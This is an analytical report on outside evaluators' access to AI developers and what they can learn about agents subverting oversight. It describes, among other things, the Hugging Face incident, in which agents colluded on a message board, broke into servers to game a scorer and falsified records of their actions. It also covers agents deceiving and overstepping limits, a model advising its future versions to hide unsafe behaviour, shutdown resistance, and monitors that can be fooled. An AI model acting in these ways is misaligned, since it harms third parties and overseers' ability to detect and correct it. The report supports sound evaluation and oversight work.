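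Claims about the worst plausible conduct need much more evidence than claims about typical conduct, because a developer runs its agents so many times. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 tests and sees no subversion. By a common statistical rule of thumb, she can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If the company then gives its agents a million tasks, as many as 3,000 could involve subversion without contradicting her result. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, she would need about three million tests with no subversion. The calculation also works only if the model behaves the same way at work as it does in tests.

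### Means, motive and opportunity

Counting the tests in which a model behaves well can't settle whether it would act against its developer, so METR split the question into parts. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) deals with one bad outcome, a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR asked whether agents inside AI companies had the means to start one (what harmful actions they could take), the motive (whether they might try) and the opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

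A rogue deployment is unlikely if the model lacks means, motive or opportunity, so an evaluator can find reassurance by ruling out any one of them. Evaluators can use capability tests to assess means, past conduct for motive, and knowledge of the company's monitoring for opportunity. The three are not fully independent, however, because a skilled enough agent can create its own opportunity by defeating a monitor.

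The assessment covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Besides access to their best internal models, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR the raw chain of thought. They also described what the models could do, how staff monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four, in which it sorted six key facts under the three headings. In its progress report of June 2026, METR summarised the evidence and findings roughly as follows:

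| | Main evidence | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and information on how the companies use agents | Agents can finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress is cheap to check. They are much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent. |
| Motive | Past incidents, cheating in METR's tests, the incentives in training, and the companies' own experiments | On hard tasks, agents routinely deceive people or overstep limits in order to finish the task or appear to. METR knew of no egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. |
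| Opportunity | How the models reason, and how the companies monitor them | Models rely on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitors that read it are likely to work. Existing monitors caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied and an agent could disable or fool some of them. |

The open-ended challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In MirrorCode, one of the benchmarks, an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Agents could recreate programs that would take a person weeks. A rogue deployment would need a lot of similar engineering, but it would also need to stay hidden, and METR found agents much worse at that.

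To study motive, METR rated incidents on two scales: overreach, which is how far an agent knowingly went beyond the limits the user intended, and deceptiveness, which is what it did to avoid detection or conceal the evidence. An agent that openly ignores a restriction would score high only on overreach, while one that stays within its limits but lies about a failed test would score high only on deceptiveness. METR put little weight on benchmarks of a model's tendencies or on staged demonstrations of misalignment. It relied more on what agents had done when given real work or a hard challenge.

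The evidence on opportunity depends heavily on how the models work. METR learned from the companies that their most capable models could not carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. This is more reassuring than a record of good behaviour, because a misbehaving model would still have to write such reasoning down. The results of METR's three weeks inside Anthropic that March were mixed. Its researcher, playing a misbehaving model, got past some monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately.

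METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

The first half of that conclusion is about what agents could have done, and METR doesn't claim that any had tried. The second half is reassuring only if somebody investigates. A company that suspects nothing might not look for a rogue deployment for some time, and a small one could do damage in the meantime. The agents' weakness at stealth and strategy might also disappear with the next model. METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

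METR stands by its conclusions and thinks its deep access let it state them without the caveats that earlier projects needed. It also acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to hold companies firmly to account, and that any company could have left silently along the way. It left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the risk. The report may therefore slightly favor the companies, though probably not enough to reverse the main finding.

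METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. By the end of November it had published its study of acceleration at Anthropic and agreed on new work at OpenAI, but each project concerns a single company and neither replaces the planned exercise.

### When a model recognises the test

Benchmarks of a model's tendencies should be discounted because the model may realise it is being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research studied scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended aims, and tried to train it away using what OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes as an early method. The training at first seemed to work well. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the rate of deceptive behaviour in models such as o3 and o4-mini fell from around 13% to 0.4%.

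But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition itself lowered the rate of scheming. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore have occurred because the models recognised the test, and it is impossible to tell how much from those figures alone.

A test can become much less informative if a model recognises that it is being tested, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would subvert its developer, and that a trustworthy model would pass her test 99% of the time. If an untrustworthy model would not recognise the test and would pass only 30% of the time, a pass should lower her estimate from 10% to about 3%. If it would recognise the test and pass 95% of the time, a pass should lower her estimate only to 9.6%, so she learns almost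 nothing from the result.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI gives the example of a test in which the model should refuse a dangerous instruction. The model may correctly infer that this is an alignment test but wrongly conclude that the tester rewards obedience, and so carry out the instruction. An evaluator who saw only the result might attribute it to a willingness to do harm, when it was partly due to a wrong guess about the scoring.

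An evaluator can't just throw out the tests that the model recognised, because it is often hard to tell which those are. OpenAI and Apollo Research use "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how it is being tested or scored. Late in training aimed at raising capabilities, some of this reasoning became so elaborate that the researchers struggled to tell even whether the model thought it was in an alignment evaluation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, note that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. They think current models still offer a chance to study the problem directly.

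More realistic tests would help, but only to a limited extent. The most realistic test of a model that works on AI research would use the developer's own code, tools and unfinished projects, which outside evaluators don't have. A model that has learned to expect tests everywhere might also mistake real work for a test. It would then behave well on that work, but the developer would be relying on it to keep making the mistake.

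### What training records and logs of real use add

An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by studying how the model came to behave as it does. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine the later stages of training as a standard part of safety work. They would look at checkpoints, the model's attempts at training tasks, task environments, rewards, example data, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

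Earlier checkpoints, training rewards and the developer's response to cheating can each reveal something that a test of the finished model would miss. An early checkpoint may be worse at recognising tests, and comparing several checkpoints could show when a bad behaviour appeared. The rewards show whether training reinforced that behaviour, regardless of how the final model acts during an evaluation. The developer's response matters because an engineer who finds a model cheating can either repair the flawed task or penalise the cases she caught. Penalising those cases might teach the model to cheat less visibly.

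Logs of real use, by contrast, record what the model did with actual permissions, on work that nobody had set up to catch it misbehaving. But they cover only the situations that have come up so far. A model that has never had access to its successor's training code has had no chance to tamper with it, so a clean log is little help in deciding whether to grant that access. An agent with broad permissions might also be able to alter the log.

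The events that led to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 are the best argument for examining training. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, about two months before they used one to organise the attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. That seems right, and a test before launch might never have taken place anyway, because most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It is unclear whether an outsider with the training records would have noticed the message boards in May and seen why they mattered.

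It is also unclear how evaluators would test for a schemer, even with perfect access to training records, because nobody has yet seen one emerge outside an experiment, as the essay *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* concedes. Developers have little reason to hand over some of their most valuable secrets until evaluators have a proven method, and evaluators can hardly develop one without seeing how frontier models are trained. The essay proposes building up gradually, starting with checkpoints alone and then moving on to the data.

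### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (16 November 2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. Of the agreed assessments, this one most directly addresses the risk that one model could corrupt the next.

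OpenAI's announcement, quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), frames the assessment as four claims that Apollo will test. All four are reassuring, and Apollo's job is in effect to look for evidence against them. The table describes what that evidence might look like and how a false claim could still pass Apollo's tests.

| Claim | Evidence that would refute it | How a false claim could survive |
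|---|---|---|
| 1. Training did not incentivize subversion. | Training records in which covert misconduct regularly scored higher than honest work | The grader missed the misconduct, and so did the people who searched the records. |
| 2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion. | One repeatable case in a well-designed test | The model recognised the tests. |
| 3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use. | One confirmed attempt | The logs are incomplete, or the attempt looked like an ordinary error. |
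| 4. Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. | A known act of subversion that left no trace in the model's written reasoning | Real cases are rare, and artificial ones are too easy to detect. |

One good counterexample would refute the second or third claim. The first needs more judgment, because almost any imperfect grader will sometimes reward cheating, and Apollo will have to decide how much rewarded cheating counts as an incentive for subversion. Its earlier work with OpenAI gives some reason to doubt the first claim. As reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly put the grader's preferences ahead of the user's instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. A model that mainly pursues the grader's approval has a reason to hide things from everyone else, though favouring the grader isn't itself subversion.

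UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes an earlier OpenAI finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. If "future versions" means later models or checkpoints, this is close to a clear case of one model trying to corrupt another. If it means only later stretches of the same long task, the behaviour is still deceptive but much less alarming. Apollo would need the original records to determine which it was and whether the notes had any effect.

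The third claim may be the hardest to establish because it requires showing that no subversion occurred. OpenAI limits the assessment to agreed models and periods, so Apollo could at most support the claim for those. It could strengthen that narrower claim by planting staged cases of subversion in the logs and measuring how many its search finds. If it found 19 of 20 planted cases and no real ones, readers would have some idea how much weight to give the lack of real cases.

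The fourth claim is important because evaluators will use the model's written reasoning to look for evidence about the other three. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, offers moderately encouraging evidence. It reports that monitors that read the chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only actions. The researchers' tests also identified simple models that had been deliberately trained to obscure their reasoning. But the researchers warn that readable reasoning may be fragile, and that a different training procedure, different data or larger scale could erode it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) therefore treats monitorability as something to measure repeatedly as models change.

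A developer can damage this readability by accident. If the grader scores the model's reasoning as well as its answer, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well but reveals less to a monitor. OpenAI accidentally did this in training and investigated the consequences. An outside review from Redwood Research, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. This matters for METR's spring findings, which relied partly on statements from the four companies that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Such statements can be honest without ruling out accidental training, which an evaluator with the training records could check for.

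### METR's open-ended search

METR's agreed alignment assessment at OpenAI starts from a single training run, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, whereas Apollo starts from four claims about several stages of a model's lifecycle. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for any kind of misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR will set its own priorities within that run. It can sample from checkpoints, read the model's attempts at training tasks and tests, and review the records of OpenAI's monitors, then design new experiments based on what it finds.

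Apollo's approach makes a clean result easier to interpret, since readers will know which claim Apollo tried to refute and how. METR's is more likely to find behavior nobody thought to look for. For example, agents that leave messages for one another during training are not obviously subverting anything, so a search for subversion might miss them, and an investigator free to follow up anything odd would have a better chance of finding them. But when METR finds nothing, readers will find it harder to tell what it has ruled out. Its result will also apply to only one run, and a smaller run with worse tasks could produce a worse model.

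The two assessments overlap enough that each can be used to check the other. If Apollo found no incentive for subversion in some part of training, but METR found that agents in that part had cheated and concealed it, one of them would need to explain the discrepancy.

OpenAI has given two other organisations related tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will analyse them during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In principle, such analysis could show that a model has recognised a test even when its written reasoning doesn't mention it.

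None of the four engagements addresses whether today's techniques are likely to keep working on more capable models, which Charnock and colleagues class as an alignment question. For a developer using one model to build the next, that question is at least as pressing as whether the current model behaves well.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July incident shows what subversion by a large group of agents can look like. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to complete by the permitted route. Some agents began looking for ways to cheat, discovered that others were running at the same time, and set up a message board.

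The outside inquiry's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the board over the next five days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. By 11 July, roughly 700 of them were attacking Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

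The agents' written reasoning makes their motive fairly clear. They wanted the automated scorer to pass them on tasks they could not complete, and they hoped that Hugging Face held information about how the scorer worked. Stealing the correct answers seems to have been less important to them. This fits METR's finding from the spring that agents overstep limits to finish a task or appear to finish it, without any known attempt to gain long-term power. It also shows that the finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because agents with this limited motive still broke into another company's servers.

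Two details suggest that the agents were acting partly for the group, rather than just cutting corners individually. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but more than 90% of the 533 active on the board during it quickly joined in. They explained that the research would help the whole group and that they wanted to help their "peers". Some also risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for others. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behaviour, but the investigators had no mandate to pursue it.

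The agents could also do more by cooperating. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. An evaluator who tests agents one at a time could therefore underestimate what they can do together, perhaps badly.

The findings on concealment bear on Apollo's fourth claim. At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. In every case the investigators saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents also seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. The investigators learned most of what they know about the subversion from that reasoning. The falsified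 entries they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

### Six days of investigation

The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. On the first two visits, Wijk and colleagues worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. This sample can show how the attack was done but not how common the conduct was, because it leaves out agents that saw the message board and did nothing.

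For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for contact with the board. To test how complete the set was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Other evaluators could use this method to check a developer's data without searching the developer's systems themselves.

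The investigators had no direct access to infrastructure data and could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. Their agreement limited them to seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what instructions those models had, and what they did and why. It excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

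That last omission is important because it concerns the worst the model could plausibly do. The team could establish what the agents did, and to a large extent why, but without the model they could not change the situation and see what else it would do. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the access METR thinks a full inquiry needs. Investigators would run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also have complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data to see how often similar incidents had happened there. A still deeper inquiry would involve retraining models without certain parts of the data to see whether the behaviour went away. At OpenAI, the team interviewed nine researchers and had most of the relevant transcripts.

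Even so, the investigators had far more material than three people could read. The board's records contained about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of some 6,000 files, along with roughly 63,000 separate messages. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. The AI agents that did much of the analysis also wrote well over a thousand pages of their own. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they often had to rely on the agents' analysis without verifying it.

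Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of whatever agent it was reading about, which may have made the attackers' conduct sound more reasonable, or their teamwork more impressive, than it was. They also could not rule out that the model had lied. They noticed no lies, but were not confident that they would have. A model from a different developer might have been safer, though OpenAI would probably have been reluctant to send its transcripts to a rival.

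The report's numbers are more reliable than its accounts of what agents were thinking, because the team could check many of the numbers against the raw data. The accounts call for particular caution where nobody read the whole transcript. The investigators say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can study by hand, but they don't think they could have managed without the AI agents in the time they had.

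The investigation also left open whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. California's attorney general has since alleged, in a lawsuit against OpenAI reported by ITPro, that it was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested that figure. If it is even roughly right, tighter security around one kind of test will not be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports a broader warning from the researchers who studied the attack, that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If so, developers would also have to find out what in training makes agents willing to take part in such incidents. METR's search of OpenAI's largest training run is the first agreed assessment that might help to answer that.

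## What evaluators may see: models, systems, documents and staff

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack could not run the main model, so they learned very little about what else its agents might do. Any limit on access prevents evaluators from answering some questions, and readers of their reports need to know which ones.

### Six kinds of access

The most common kind of access is an interface to the model, which lets evaluators see what the model can do when prompted. The commercial version is often not enough. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that guardrails on the commercial product can hide the full extent of a model's abilities. Caps on requests may also leave evaluators with too few results to be statistically meaningful.

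Access to a model's internals helps evaluators see how it reached an answer and whether it can do more than its answers show. These internals include activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs), gradients (which show how changing each weight would change the output) and log-probabilities (which show how likely the model rated each possible next word). Suppose a model would give a certain short, dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 100 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With log-probabilities, she could check that answer directly and find that its probability is 0.1%.

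Checkpoints and training data show when a behaviour appeared and whether training rewarded it. Evaluators also need access to live infrastructure, meaning the company's working systems, including the agents now running, their permissions, and the monitors that watch them, to check whether the safeguards the company describes are in place. METR needed this kind of access in March to find the setting that hid agents from Anthropic's monitors.

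Documents show what the company knew and how it decided to respond. The private version of Anthropic's August risk report, for example, gave METR the central estimate of the speed-up that the public version left out.

Evaluators can talk to staff to learn what nobody wrote down, such as which rules people skip when they are busy. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. METR tried to mark the conclusions that relied on this evidence, since readers could not check it themselves.

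These kinds of access are more useful together than separately. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was down for a week in June, which an evaluator might otherwise never have looked into. The evaluator could then check the incident log to see whether the engineer was right, and read the agents' transcripts to see what they did that week.

### A test the model had practised

Too little access can produce a false negative, where the evaluation misses a model's dangerous ability or habit. Some evaluators test whether a model resists being shut down. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, said that only training data and evaluation logs can show whether a developer trained its model to do well on such a test.

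In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an evaluator gives a model 100 tasks through an interface and, partway through each one, tells it that she is about to switch it off. The model never interferes, so she reports that it does not resist shutdown. Later she gets access to the training data and finds thousands of examples that closely resemble her test. She runs the test on a checkpoint from before that training, and it disables the shutdown script in 20 runs out of 100. She then rewrites the test so that a routine maintenance job, instead of a message, triggers the shutdown. The finished model disables the script in 15 runs out of 100, which shows that the training changed its behavior in the original situation but had little effect beyond it.

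The evaluator could have run the rewritten test through the interface on the first day. But she had no reason to distrust a perfect score, and there are too many ways to rewrite a test to try them all. The training examples showed her which features the model had practised on, and therefore which to change. The developer may not have meant to deceive anyone. An engineer who sees a model fail a well-known safety test may well train the failure away and believe that the problem is fixed.

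### What "appropriate" access means in Europe

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers, asks its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it, and time. "Appropriate" may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", which gives companies little guidance on what to share. In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues match each phrase to an access level. These levels describe what an evaluator can see, and are separate from Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be.

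| Level | Access to the model | Information | Phrase in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and answers, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a model that poses low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as log-probabilities | Substantial | "The state of the art" | A significant jump in capabilities |
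| AL3 | White-box: full internals, and the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | A step change in capabilities, or a deployment decision that depends on the result |

The paper treats time as a third aspect of access, ranging from none before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. White-box access would not have helped them much on that schedule, because designing new tests, running them and fixing problems takes time.

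The researchers matched the levels to the phrases using their own judgment, and they expect the match to change as practice improves. As it stands, a developer can offer "best practice" while showing evaluators almost nothing beyond the model's answers. That may accurately describe the industry at the start of 2026, but it sets a low minimum standard.

The levels also leave a gap for models that help build their successors. They cover access to a model, information about it, and time to test it, but have no separate category for access to live infrastructure or conversations with staff. An AL3 evaluator could study a model, including its weights, without knowing how many copies of it were rewriting the company's training code at the time.

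### The security case against wide access

Evaluators ask for access to some of an AI company's most valuable property. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a stalemate in which developers restrict access because they fear leaks, leaving evaluators without the information to do their job well. The three wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

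They divide the dangers into seven categories:

- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities by someone who doesn't have the original;
- manipulation of the model;
- jailbreaks and other ways around its safety measures;
- accidental exposure of secrets;
- stolen or misused login details;
- access that outlasts the evaluation.

Any of these could lead to someone using the model as a weapon. The paper's Access–Risk Matrix gives an indicative severity rating for each combination of the seven categories and six types of access, which range from simple queries to model internals, training data, evaluation data and computing infrastructure. A developer can use the matrix to identify the risks of a particular access request and choose a safeguard for it, instead of treating all access as equally dangerous. For example, an evaluator who can only send prompts would struggle to steal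 the weights but might well discover a jailbreak.

Google funded the project and, as a frontier developer, has an interest in how much access outsiders get, though evaluators also took part in the workshops. The matrix covers evaluations before and after a model's deployment, so applying it to people who work inside a company for months requires some extrapolation.

Some of the risks are concrete. Charnock and colleagues' January paper cites research showing that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. An evaluator with a version of the model that never refuses could ask it for help with a cyberattack. The risk that evaluators carry know-how between companies already exists, because METR has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI.

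Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual safeguards and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. The principles come from ordinary computer security. People should have only the access their work requires, for only as long as they need it, and everyone should plan as if a breach will happen. Charnock and colleagues' January paper gives examples from other industries, including accounts that deactivate automatically, background checks, reading rooms for sensitive documents and logs of every file a visitor opens. METR, an evaluator, published its own approach to protecting confidential information in February 2026.

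OpenAI used several of these measures in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, both researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, and they found several new vulnerabilities despite the tight physical security.

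A developer that owns an evaluator's laptop can stop her from copying files, but it may also be able to see what she reads and who writes to her. An employee with a complaint might therefore reasonably prefer to contact her another way.

In principle, privacy-preserving tools could avoid much of the problem. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer where an evaluator's test could run on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a statement about its model is true without revealing the evidence. Charnock and colleagues warn in their January paper that these tools probably have to become more efficient on large computations before developers can rely on them at scale. Enclaves also require all parties to be online at once. Both tools suit questions written in advance, so they would do little for an investigator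 who wants to browse.

The principle of least access is also hard to apply when evaluators don't know in advance what they will need. SecureBio can say what it needs to test a model's knowledge of viruses, but METR can't list the files it will need to find a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. For open-ended work, a developer has to rely less on narrow permissions and more on vetting, contracts, logs and controlled devices.

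### Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's contracts

Two developers had such arrangements in place by late 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers for outside evaluators, which Anthropic announced on 15 October. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations. SecureBio, currently in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information, and those in the top tier also get employee-like access. Evaluators in both upper tiers have broader rights to publish.

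Only METR is in the top tier, with a team of six. Anthropic described its other partnerships, including the one with Accenture, as early-stage, with more limited access. Anthropic was also talking to Hugging Face.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced separate agreements, rather than tiers, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a particular task. UA.News and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) give the terms of the agreement with Apollo, whose team also has six people. The table compares these terms with those of Anthropic's top tier.

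| | Anthropic: METR | OpenAI: Apollo | OpenAI: METR, Goodfire and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Running since October 2026 | Four months | First phase agreed in November 2026; Transluce plans further work in 2027 |
| Systems and data | Company hardware, office space, and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Relevant code and datasets, records of reinforcement learning (with reasoning and rewards where available), monitoring systems, and checkpoints that Apollo can query | METR: checkpoints and records from one large training run. Goodfire: signals from inside models during training. Transluce: OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations |
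| Staff contact | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk | Employees approved by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | Discussions with the responsible researchers and engineers, where OpenAI judges that the assessment needs them |
| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything outside the agreed models, periods and questions; information withheld for security, intellectual property or technical reasons; internal Slack | METR's alignment work: other training runs. All three: internal Slack |

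The Goodfire entry draws on IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*. METR also has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to conduct a second assessment there, of OpenAI's monitors, but they were still discussing its scope in November.

The arrangements differ mainly in what staff may share by default. At Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), an employee can tell METR's team anything except information in the listed categories. At OpenAI, Apollo can discuss agreed subjects with approved people. An Anthropic engineer who notices something odd that no contract mentions can therefore raise it with METR, whereas an OpenAI engineer would first have to check whether she was approved to talk to Apollo and whether the agreement covered the subject.

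OpenAI's approach suits Apollo's task better than it would an open-ended search, because Apollo is testing four stated claims and can work out much of what it needs in advance. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold data just because they are unfavourable. That promise is hard to check, because if OpenAI refuses to share a file on security grounds, Apollo can't easily tell whether the file was sensitive or embarrassing without reading it. Apollo may tell the public which questions it could not assess, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse too often.

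### How much like an employee?

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised "employee-like access" in September. Neither arrangement fully delivers it, though OpenAI's falls much further short.

The disputed exclusion at Anthropic is model architecture, the design of the network and how information flows through it. Few people would object to withholding customer data or legal advice from evaluators, but architecture can matter a great deal for safety. METR's reassuring findings in the spring relied on models having to write down long chains of reasoning, and a new design might let a model do more of that reasoning internally. An evaluator who doesn't know the design would have to discover the change from the model's behaviour, perhaps after the company had begun using the model to build its successor.

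Anthropic's reason for the exclusion is that architectures have a high risk of leaking, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report. This is a serious reason, because a company can guard weights, which are enormous files, but an expert can remember the main idea of a new design and leave with it. As a compromise, Anthropic could answer specific questions, such as whether a model can pass reasoning from one step to the next in any form except text, and keep the rest of the design secret.

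At OpenAI, the dispute is about evaluators' access to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it can have a substantive conversation with her. An employee worried about her managers would therefore have to reveal herself to the company before she could tell Apollo why. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. She values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots".

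OpenAI partly addresses this by letting assessors ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and ask the company to confirm in a formal statement something they heard informally. Formal confirmation could prevent mistakes, since an engineer's informal remark may be out of date or wrong. But it also gives the company a say when an evaluator most needs an independent source. Apollo can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way.

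Von Arx also objected that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack. Official documents usually record what a company decided, while messages show who disagreed, how long an alert went unanswered, and what people thought of a test before they wrote it up. But a company's Slack also contains unrelated projects, personnel matters and probably much about architecture, so giving outsiders all of it would violate the principle of least access. OpenAI could open only the channels in which staff discuss monitoring, evaluations and incidents. An assessor would still see less than an employee does, but could check whether the official account matched what staff told one another at the time.

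OpenAI's general reply to the criticism is that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time and help establish best practices. OpenAI is right that there is no agreed standard. The voluntary AEF-1 standard covers external evaluations in general and requires only "sufficient" technical access. Charnock and colleagues' September paper recommends terms for embedded work, and on 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and be open about limits on access, but developers don't have to follow either.

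The reply doesn't really address the complaint. Altman had promised a level of access that OpenAI can define without an industry standard, because it knows what its own employees can open and whom they can talk to. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. When OpenAI announced the programme, it cited a different commitment, the White House accord, in which it had agreed only to independent assessments of its safety controls. The programme seems to meet that commitment comfortably, and it goes well beyond the few days of testing that evaluators used to get.

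### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The case is the best available evidence on whether employees can safely talk to evaluators, but the two sides disagree about almost every important point.

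The Wall Street Journal reports that in September, OpenAI's security team called the three employees into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security officers saw that some of them had set their Signal messages to the researcher to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

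OpenAI first said, on 1 October, that it had fired the three employees for mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported. Eight days later, in a fuller statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it said it had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in public, but did not say what that breach was. It also insisted that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it was still committed to embedding outside assessors.

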